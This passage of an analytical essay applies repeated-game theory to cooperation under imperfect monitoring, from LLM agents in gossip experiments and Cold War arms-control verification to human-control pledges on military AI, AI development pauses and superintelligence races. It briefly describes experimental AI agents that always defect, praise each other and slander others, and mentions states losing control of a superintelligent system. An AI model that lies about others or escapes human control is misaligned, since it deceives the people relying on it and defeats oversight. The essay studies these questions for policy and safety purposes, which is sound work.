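Gossip helped every model, although the results for Gemini and Qwen varied widely between runs. It also helped when some agents lied. When Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest, most models still earned more than the liars. However, the games were very short. The reported scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, although the prompt described the game as endless.

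In theory, gossip can support cooperation if the discount factor is at least c/b. Recipients have no reason to lie, since what they say about others does not affect their own future. But the strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof has a flaw. Donors are supposed to refuse anyone who has been reported for defecting, but the refused recipient then truthfully reports that the donor defected. A donor would therefore rather donate than ruin his own reputation by punishing a cheat. The players can avoid this if everyone stops donating after any reported defection, or if recipients report whether a refusal was justified, which they can do in ordinary language. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a good-or-bad mark, several models cooperated less.

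### Can strangers cooperate without gossip?

Zhu and colleagues also claim that under private monitoring, the only equilibrium of their infinitely repeated game is for everyone to defect. This seems to conflict with Kandori (1992), who showed that people who meet at random can sustain cooperation even if each knows only what happened in their own encounters.

In Kandori's model, players use a contagious version of the grim trigger. Each player cooperates until he or his partner defects in a match, and from then on he defects against everybody. If one player in a group of six cheats another, both defect in the next round, usually against two new people, and the whole group can be defecting by the fourth round. The cheat soon suffers from this collapse, which deters him if he is patient enough. However, the players must also have a reason to pass the punishment on instead of trying to contain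 it.

Zhu and colleagues' proof excludes contagion by assuming that agents respond only to public information. A recipient who got nothing therefore cannot act on that knowledge when he next becomes a donor. Zhu and colleagues also assume that no pair meets twice, whereas Kandori's players keep meeting members of the same group. In a fixed group, this rule forces the game to end. Eight agents, for instance, run out of new partners after seven rounds, and a known last round rules out cooperation. The game can go on forever only with an unlimited supply of strangers, among whom a chain of defections would almost never reach the original cheat. Their conclusion therefore holds for the game they describe, but it depends on the matching rule and does not follow from private monitoring alone.

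Human subjects have not had much success with contagion either. As Aoyagi and colleagues recount, John Duffy and Jack Ochs rematched subjects at random within groups of 6 or 14 and found that cooperation collapsed, even where theory allowed it. Later experiments achieved cooperation only in very small groups. One mistake or one habitual defector is enough to start the collapse, and the strategy has no way to stop it.

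### What short games with small stakes leave out

The leniency in these experiments may not carry over to a firm that could lose its market or a government that fears an attack, because subjects risked very little money by overlooking a bad signal. Subjects earned about 33 dollars on average in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment and 18 euros in Dvorak and Fehrler's. In an experiment in Tokyo, a round of mutual cooperation was worth 36 yen to each player.

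The games were also too short to test much of the theory. They lasted between 5 and 30 rounds on average, while the reviews of 100 periods described earlier work at a discount factor of 0.9999. Kayaba and colleagues' subjects did not look further back when signals were poor, but we can infer little from this about partners who expect to deal with each other for decades.

Subjects also had practice. Aoyagi and colleagues showed them the full record of actions and signals after each game, so they could learn how often a bad signal was a false alarm. Under private monitoring, the gap between cooperation rates after good and bad signals grew from about 25 percentage points in the first game to 54 in the last. Firms and governments seldom get to start a relationship over, and nobody tells them afterwards which of their suspicions were right.

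The experimenters fixed the error rate and told the subjects what it was. Players could choose whether to cheat, but they could not spend money to hide their cheating or to get better evidence of their partner's.

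## Arms control when violations can be hidden

Governments, unlike laboratory subjects, can try to hide their own violations and uncover those of others. They can develop weapons in civilian institutes, pay for spies and satellites, and bargain over what inspectors may see. The Soviet Union violated two treaties it signed in 1972, and the violations took very different courses because one was much easier for other states to see.

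### Germs in civilian laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research. Satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons.

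In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology laboratory. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not inspect it.

The Sverdlovsk allegation was still in dispute in 1987. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) compared the Reagan administration's list that year of twelve alleged Soviet violations with a reply from the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control. Six of the disputes, including the one over Sverdlovsk, were mainly about facts.

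The United States repeated the accusation but never took it to the Security Council. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev's government in 1990, and their experts visited several Soviet sites in January 1991.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia officially declared that year that its offensive work had run from 1946 to March 1992, so the violation had lasted 17 years. The United States has since accused Russia of continuing the programme, which Russia denies. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

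### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could also help guide a missile defence. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's.

Around 1980, the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. American satellites found it in 1983, and the United States raised it that year in the treaty's commission for such disputes. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

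Few outsiders believed this. According to O'Neill, both the administration and the Arms Control Association regarded Krasnoyarsk, an item on the 1987 list, as a violation. Construction still continued until 1987, about four years after the Americans had found the site. The Reagan administration stayed in the treaty but refused to conclude a new one on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

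*The Verification Issue*, from the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, says negotiators in the 1970s had assumed that the possibility of detection would deter violations. It did not deter the Soviet Union from building the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though a building of that size was almost certain to be seen. But satellites settled the facts about the radar, so the two governments could argue about what to do, whereas they were still arguing about what had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

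### Better evidence and more doubt

Disputes like the one over Sverdlovsk led Reagan's officials to demand verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. Game theorists found that better verification can have unexpected effects.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, studied agreements that no outside body enforces. One of his paradoxes is that states use verification technology less often when it is better. For example, suppose a state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if it is caught. The other state inspects with probability m, and an inspection finds a violation with probability d. The expected gain from a violation is 1 − 2md, so inspecting with probability 1/(2d) is just enough to remove the temptation. That probability is 83 per cent if inspections find 60 per cent of violations, but only 56 per cent if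 they find 90 per cent. Because inspections are costly, the inspecting state has no reason to inspect more often.

The evidence in this example is one-sided because one state inspects and the other can cheat. O'Neill lists an earlier version of Wittman's model among those whose evidence is a single indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent".

O'Neill's own model is also one-sided. An observer sees the evidence and decides whether to accuse the other state. The observer gets 1 if the other state complies and it makes no accusation, −1 if it lets a violation pass, and 0 if it accuses, rightly or wrongly. It therefore accuses when it thinks a violation is more likely than not.

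The inspected state gets 0 if it complies and −1 if it cheats and the observer accuses it. If it cheats and is not accused, it gets A, a number between 0 and 1 that only it knows. Let f be the probability that the observer accuses a state that cheats. The expected payoff from cheating is (1−f)A − f, so the state cheats if A is above f/(1−f). O'Neill worked out the equilibrium for two indicators, treating all values of A as equally likely.

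| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a violation after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |

The improved indicator is right more often in every case, yet a "guilty" reading from it leaves the observer less sure that the other state cheated. The other state seldom cheats because it knows that cheating has become riskier, so the observer has more reason to suspect a false alarm. Players in the two-period game ignored bad signals for the same reason, since they were certain that nobody had cheated. Here, as in Sekiguchi's equilibrium, the other side does sometimes cheat, so a bad signal is some evidence of cheating.

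The improved indicator still benefits the observer. With the original indicator, the observer is at 50–50 after an "innocent" reading, which occurs about 75 per cent of the time. With the improved one, the observer is at 50–50 only after a "guilty" reading, which occurs about 18 per cent of the time. O'Neill reports that the observer's average payoff rises from 0.73 to 0.89, but these figures add the loss from unpunished violations instead of subtracting it. Calculated correctly from his payoffs, the average rises from about 0 to 0.77, which strengthens his case.

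A better indicator can even lead to slightly more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, the new indicator detects 46 per cent of violations instead of 44 per cent and halves false alarms from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. In response, the observer accuses more cautiously. The chance of a false accusation falls from about 24 per cent to 10 per cent, while the chance of accusing a cheat hardly changes. The probability that the other state cheats rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, but both sides are still better off.

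O'Neill concludes that governments should judge verification by how well it deters violations and avoids false accusations, not by how certain it makes them about compliance. But his model has only one round, so it cannot show how an accusation affects later cooperation.

### Inspectors who see too much

States often refuse inspections, even though inspections could reveal cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who can confirm that a state is not arming may also learn how to attack it.

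In the main model, one state can secretly arm and the other can monitor it. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, a public signal reveals it with probability τ. The signal can miss a violation but produces no false alarms. If the deal breaks down, the monitoring state may attack or start an arms race.

A deal must offer the first state enough to make cheating unattractive. Write S for what the deal saves the two states together, and W for what the first state gains if it succeeds in arming. When the two states punish cheating by going back to life without a deal, the condition is

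δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλW − k.

The left side is the most the state can lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Payoffs here are totals over the whole future, not averages per period.

Suppose peace is worth 10 in total at δ = 0.9. Without a deal, conflict gives the monitoring state 7 and the other state 2, so a deal adds 1 to the total. If the second state managed to arm, it could secure 8, a gain of 6. With λ = 0.1 and k = 0.1, monitoring must detect at least 43 per cent of failed attempts. If arming succeeds 15 per cent of the time, the required detection rate rises to 75 per cent. Weapons that a state can develop quickly therefore need closer monitoring.

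Closer monitoring may also make an attack more attractive. With λ = 0.1, the deal fails if what the inspectors learn raises the value of an attack from 7 to more than about 7.5, because the monitoring state would then rather attack than pay for the other state's compliance. In some cases, any access that reveals enough about a state's weapons also reveals too much about its weaknesses for a deal to hold.

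Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see ships that took years to build. They did not agree to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because it feared they would expose how few military supplies it had.

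The Soviet Union and the United States faced the same difficulty in the 1980s, when they negotiated to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

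Similar worries have kept inspectors out of biological laboratories. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that visits would endanger military and commercial secrets.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, but it also shows a gap in their model. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid weapons work and protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

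The 2003 invasion was therefore partly a response to a false alarm, and the model rules out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it does not show that fear of inspectors caused that much of the spending.

### Violations that others keep quiet

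The American and British governments first raised Pasechnik's account with Moscow privately. A government that discovers a violation may prefer to keep it secret, and *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) examines when this helps to preserve an agreement.

In one model, an enforcer, such as the United States, sees whether state A has cheated, but state B does not know unless the enforcer publishes its evidence. Publishing may allow the enforcer to organise sanctions and make A stop. But if A keeps cheating, B may cheat too, either because A now threatens it or because B concludes that breaking the rules does little harm to a state's reputation.

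Suppose B values each state's compliance, including its own, at Ω. Its own weapons would be worth b to it, plus another d if A has them too. Under the payoffs in Carnegie and Carson's appendix, B complies if it thinks the probability that A has cheated is below (Ω−b)/d. If Ω is 5, b is 4 and d is 2, this threshold is 50 per cent. B would therefore comply if it put the probability at 30 per cent, but publishing evidence of A's cheating would raise that to 100 per cent, and B would stop complying.

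The enforcer therefore hides A's violation if A will not back down and B would cheat only if it knew about the violation. Otherwise, the enforcer publishes it. Hiding the violation works only if B is unsure how much A wants weapons. If B knew how much A wanted them, it could work out that A had cheated.

Carnegie and Carson tested this against declassified American records on secret nuclear programmes. They found that American leaders obscured violations when they thought a programme was irreversible and likely to make other states seek nuclear weapons, and otherwise usually shared their evidence. The records show leaders' reasons at the time, but Carnegie and Carson had to leave out Yugoslavia because key documents were still secret. They could also study only programmes that were eventually documented.

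A policy of silence also has a drawback, because states that know the enforcer hides some violations are less reassured when it makes no accusation. Carnegie and Carson point out in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments may also withhold evidence simply to protect their spies and technical methods. They argue that international bodies able to keep such evidence confidential can encourage governments to share it.

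### Peaceful moves that look hostile

Governments can miss violations, but they can also see hostility where there is none. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) studies what happens when two states misread each other and neither knows it has been misread.

Their stage game differs from the prisoner's dilemma because a normal state prefers peace if the other is peaceful. But each state fears that the other may be a "bad" type that is always aggressive. The states take turns moving first, and the second mover sees a signal that sometimes reports a peaceful move as aggressive but never an aggressive move as peaceful. In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, violations can be hidden but there are no false alarms.

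For example, suppose each state gets 1 from mutual peace and 0 from mutual aggression. If only one state is aggressive, it gets 0.5 and the peaceful state gets −1. Each state initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is bad, and misreads 5 per cent of peaceful moves as aggressive. The state that moves first acts peacefully if it thinks the chance that the other is bad is below about 47 per cent.

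Suppose state 1 makes a peaceful move and state 2 misreads it. State 2 raises its estimate of the probability that state 1 is bad from 10 to 69 per cent, and responds aggressively. The outcome depends on who saw the signal and how much the states remember.

- **Public signals:** state 1 knows that state 2 misread its move, so it does not take the aggression as a sign that state 2 is bad. It keeps making peaceful moves until state 2 reads one correctly, and peace returns.
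- **Private signals:** state 1 sees only the aggression. It raises its estimate that state 2 is bad to 53 per cent and becomes aggressive as well. This confirms state 2's suspicion, and the two normal states stay in conflict for ever.
- **Private signals and short memories:** each state remembers only the last move it saw from the other. After a while it realises that the conflict may well have begun with an old mistake, so it tries peace again. Conflict then comes and goes.

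When states have short memories, more accurate monitoring reduces aggression less than one might expect. In the example, normal states try peace again every three periods, and at least one of them is aggressive in about 10 per cent of periods. If they misread only 1 per cent of moves, a hostile signal is stronger evidence of a bad type, so they wait twelve periods before trying peace again. Aggression then occurs in about 6 per cent of periods, and the share stays close to that however rare mistakes become.

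The states in this model care only about the present period, so they never punish to deter future violations. The model therefore explains how trust breaks down but not how a treaty might be self-enforcing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate the cycles with Colombia's recurrent civil wars, which fit the pattern but do not rule out other explanations.

### How many agreements provide for checks

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues counted the oversight provisions in 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University and sorted the agreements into four groups. They wanted to draw lessons for military AI, where verifying human control raises further problems.

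| Level of oversight | Definition |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access rights and can confirm what states say |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports |
| Consultation | Members can raise concerns, but there is no binding mechanism |
| None | The agreement has no oversight |

The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, had no oversight. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

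These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and some of the classifications look doubtful. Wan and colleagues list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s among the agreements with independent inspection, whereas Coe and Vaynman describe the first SALT agreement as one that each side monitored alone. The count also measures what treaties provide for, which can differ from what states can see. The interwar naval treaties had no inspectors, and neither did the treaty under which American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar.

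### Few moves and lasting gains

Governments watching for a hidden weapons programme may get one useful piece of evidence in several years, whereas the members of the lysine cartel exchanged sales figures every month. The governments cannot wait for the hundreds of signals that a long review needs, and they have few chances to learn how the other side responds to an accusation.

Governments also risk far more than cartels do by acting on a false alarm. A successful cartel can survive occasional price wars that start when nobody has cheated, but a government can hardly accept an occasional war or arms race as a routine part of keeping a treaty credible. It is therefore likely to want stronger evidence before it responds, which gives a cheat more time.

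Time matters because a state that finishes a weapon in secret may become too strong to punish. In the running example, suppose a cheat has probability λ of gaining a lasting advantage that gives it 1.5 in every later period. If it fails, the other side defects for ever and it gets 0. Cheating is then worth

1.5(1−δ) + 1.5δλ,

compared with 1 for continued cooperation. If λ is above 2/3, the state does better to cheat however patient it is, because a patient state also cares more about the lasting advantage.

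Monitoring therefore has to reveal such a violation in time to prevent the gain. The Krasnoyarsk radar was revealed in time, since it never came into operation. But the Soviet biological programme had been producing weapons for years before Pasechnik defected.

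## Human-control pledges between states

A human-control pledge is a promise that a person rather than a machine will make specified kinds of decisions. A state can break such a pledge without building anything as conspicuous as the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the same drone may be able to attack on an operator's command or on its own. American and Chinese leaders have made two such pledges since 2024, and a larger group of countries has agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons.

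### What governments have promised

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording comes from the White House, and BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that China's official summary echoed it. The statement is a political declaration, not a treaty, and provides for no inspections or data exchange. It was unclear at the time whether further talks would follow.

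Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. In its summary of the meeting, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States, in its own summary, announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. They include no means of verification or enforcement.

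Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

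These promises are very different. Suppose a general orders an offensive, and a thousand drones then choose their own targets. A human launched the operation, so it satisfies Bessent's narrower description, but it breaches the broader one if no human takes part in the drones' decisions.

The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the pledge. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its subjects as nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts. Bessent also left unclear whether the two governments had agreed on any written mechanism for carrying out the pledge, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*. The pledge therefore has no known legal form or monitoring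 provisions.

The wider talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons at the end of a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

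The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Until the experts finish, there is no new pledge from Geneva to monitor. International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

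### What each side can observe

In the models, each player receives some signal about the other's action in every period. A government watching for breaches of a human-control pledge can see an attack, but usually not who or what chose the target. According to Anews, public information does not always establish how much people were involved in individual attacks.

A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. The two sides therefore disagreed only about whether a human had made the decision to attack, which is the fact that determines whether a state has kept a human-control pledge.

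In peacetime there may be no attacks to observe. The nuclear statement is an extreme case, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Neither government can tell from years without a launch whether the other has kept people in charge of launching.

### How often the evidence would be wrong

Nobody has measured the error rate of such evidence. Some errors would come from misreading events, such as mistaking a skilled operator's quick reaction for a machine's. Others would come from disagreement about what counts as human control, which better sensors could not resolve.

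Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, found this problem in the US Defense Department's rules of the time. The rules allowed a weapon to suggest targets as long as a human operator selected them, but did not make clear what selecting meant. It could mean marking each target on a screen, or only saying "go" when the weapon presented a group of them.

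Even a clear rule can become meaningless in combat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. In that case, even a genuine video of an officer pressing the button would not show that he had made the decision himself.

### Whether the two sides see the same evidence

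The United States and China monitor each other's forces mostly through separate spies, satellites and intercepted messages, so a false alarm in Washington is weak evidence that Beijing has had one too. Their signals are therefore close to conditionally independent. Under conditional independence, an ordinary trigger strategy fails if each side is sure that the other intends to comply. Washington and Beijing are far from sure of that, so they would probably take a bad signal seriously, as did the laboratory subjects who knew that many partners defected.

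The new incident channel could give the two governments something closer to a shared record. If a Chinese drone attacked because of a malfunction, Beijing could say so before Washington responded. But nobody can verify such a message without further evidence, and a government that had broken the pledge would also blame a malfunction. The channel may still prevent mistakes. The analysis in War on the Rocks cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that it says nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

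### Patience and the means to retaliate

The discount factor depends on how long the governments must wait for new evidence and whether they expect the agreement to last. Biden left office about two months after the Lima statement. A promise known only from a minister's television interview leaves a successor little to uphold.

The temptation to cheat also varies. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) identifies speed as probably the strongest military motive for autonomous weapons. A few seconds of delay hardly matter against a much weaker enemy, but against an equal one they can cause a state to lose a weapon before it fires. The gain from breaking a pledge would therefore be greatest in a war between the states that made it, when they would also have the least reason to protect their future relations.

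A government that suspected a breach could answer in kind by letting its own machines make the decisions it had pledged to leave to humans. In the running example, a cooperator loses 1.5 in any period when its opponent defects. But autonomous American drones would do China little immediate harm in peacetime. In the nuclear case, answering in kind would mean letting AI decide on a launch, a threat that would be hard to believe because carrying it out could endanger the state making it as much as its rival.

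Governments could use other penalties, such as restrictions on chip exports. The United States tightened its restrictions on China three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But a penalty deters cheating only if the other side expects to avoid it by complying, and Washington restricts chips mainly to keep its lead in AI. Bessent said this competition would not affect the pledge, so China has little reason to think that keeping the pledge would bring it more chips.

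### An illustrative calculation

The following example shows how much the accuracy of the evidence could matter. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has estimated the payoffs from keeping or breaking these pledges. Two governments play the running example with g = l = 0.5 and use the two-state strategy. In every period, each government gets one signal of whether the other kept its pledge.

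| Signal accuracy | Payoff, compared with 1 for full cooperation | Minimum discount factor | Average periods before the first mistaken punishment, if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Strategy impossible | None is high enough | – |
| 70% | 0.625 | 0.83 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.833 | 0.56 | 18 |
| 90% | 0.938 | 0.42 | 63 |

The strategy fails at 55 per cent accuracy because it needs signals that are correct more than two-thirds of the time. At 70 per cent accuracy and δ = 0.9, a government in the Good state would have to start punishing after more than half of its bad signals, so one of the two governments would wrongly do so after about three periods.

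With a minimum discount factor of 0.83, the governments could discount the future by at most about 17 per cent a year if new evidence arrived once a year, and by less than 4 per cent a year if it arrived once every five years. These rates include the risk that a new leader would abandon the pledge.

Other strategies might do better at 55 per cent accuracy, but under the earlier information bound, both sides could cooperate in 90 per cent of periods only if the discount factor were at least 0.98. The governments would gain more from better evidence than from a different strategy.

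### Sealed records of each attack

Advance inspections are unlikely to provide it. Armies would object to inspectors reading their weapons' software, and could install a different version after they left. Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after an attack that a person had controlled it. Their system would work as follows:

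1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands he gave, a video of his hands on the controls, and codes identifying him and his commander. His government keeps this record.
2. A device at the control station calculates a hash of the record. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record, and from which nobody can reconstruct the contents. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to examination.
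3. The glass box stores the hash with the time of the command and sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international body periodically collect the hashes.
5. If the body later questions an attack, the government hands over the original record. The inspectors recalculate the hash, compare it with the stored one, and check that the command came before the shot.

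In Altmann's 2024 version, the body could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as when a weapon reacted too quickly for a person to have been in control. It would wait until the records no longer had military value, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. He thinks the cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons, and that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks.

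Random checks would work best against repeated cheating. Suppose the inspecting body examines a random 5 per cent of attacks and detects every violation among them. A state that lets machines decide on 20 attacks would have a 64 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 5 per cent if it did so only once.

If the body published the findings of its checks, all the parties would learn of a violation together and could coordinate their response, as they can with a public signal.

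A cheat could try to avoid the system by using unregistered weapons, and Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating systematically. An honest state could also come under suspicion if it lost a record or a glass box failed. And the system could show that an operator gave a command, but not how carefully he considered it. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, which is much harder to check than the time of a command.

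### Examining weapons after use

Investigators can sometimes find evidence without the attacker's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining drones that have crashed or been shot down. Both sides in Ukraine have used more than a million drones and lost many of them, and the wreckage may contain flight logs, images and components that help show how a drone worked.

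Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously. The presence of such a chip proves little, because a drone under human control may use one to process images or steer itself at the end of its flight. He also considers the lack of any means of receiving remote commands strong evidence of autonomy. But a drone would not need remote commands if a person had chosen a fixed target before launch, so investigators would also have to show that it could find a target for itself.

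The behaviour of drones in battle could provide further clues about whether humans control them. If hundreds of drones adapt to events together, an operator is probably not controlling each one. But drones following preprogrammed routes may look similar from a distance, even though they don't choose any targets.

Attackers can fit drones with self-destruct mechanisms or encrypt the drones' data, and investigators have fewer reference files for military models than for commercial ones. The side under attack usually recovers the wreckage, and it has a motive to accuse its enemy. Two states at peace may have no wreckage to examine unless their weapons are used in another war. Forensic examination could therefore improve the evidence about drones in an active war, but it offers little help with the Lima or Shenzhen pledges in peacetime.

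### When a violation cannot be punished

Evidence that arrives after an attack is useful only if the other side can still respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a case in which it may soon be too late. Two countries have agreed to pause the development of their most advanced AI while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader, and either country could secretly resume development. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

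| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan chose these numbers for illustration. On the scale of the running example, they give g of about 0.47 and l of about 0.27.

If one country cheats, monitoring produces a finding at a rate of m per month. Findings are always true and both countries see them, so the game leaves out the problems of private monitoring. If a finding comes in time, the other country resumes development too and both get 1.0. The other country prefers this to the 0.6 it would get by waiting, so its threat to resume is credible. If no finding comes in time, the cheating country gets 3.2 and the game ends.

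Let w be the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The chance that no finding arrives within that time is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1−e^(−mw)).

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Monitoring therefore needs only a 32 per cent chance of detecting cheating in time, which means a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

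Monitoring at a rate of m findings per month costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m can be at most about 0.056. To reach 0.383 at that rate, the countries need at least 6.9 months in which to respond.

The countries can sustain the agreement only while a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up with the leader. At the start of the pause it would need 12 months, but both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause. By month 12, a secret programme would catch up in 8.6 months, and by month 24 in 5.7. The catch-up time falls below the 6.9-month threshold at month 18.9, even though neither country has cheated and the visible gap between them has not changed.

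The date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. A two-month delay in responding to a finding makes cooperation end earlier, in month 10.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, it can last until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

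A successful breakout puts the cheating state beyond punishment, however patient the two countries are, as does finishing a weapon in secret. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sees the same danger in monitoring the training of AI models. If inspectors discover a prohibited model only after its developers have copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

The result depends on what counts as decisive. Gan assumes that a follower gains a lasting advantage as soon as it passes the leader's paused system. But in the model's calculations, a leader that restarts on schedule at month 36 still reaches the final stage of development first. If all that mattered was reaching that stage first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

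Gan also considers a case where an unrestricted race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the figure that the physical part of the model produces. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing, so its threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. Like a threat to automate nuclear launches, a threat to join a dangerous race is weak because carrying it out would hurt both sides.

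The danger of breaking a human-control pledge depends on what the machines are allowed to do. A state that secretly lets drones choose targets in a long war may gain an advantage that its enemy can still counter. A surprise attack run by machines could be over before any investigation began, and Altmann's checks might come a year too late.

### When imperfect verification may be enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about agreements on AI development. They consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that tried to build it could provoke an attack by its rivals, lose control of the system, or allow a few people at home to gain overwhelming power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state aware of these dangers would not want to build superintelligence if it trusted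 its rivals not to.

They call this situation a trust dilemma. Like the normal states in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only out of fear that the other will defect. Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Those last two numbers are probably reversed, since otherwise holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

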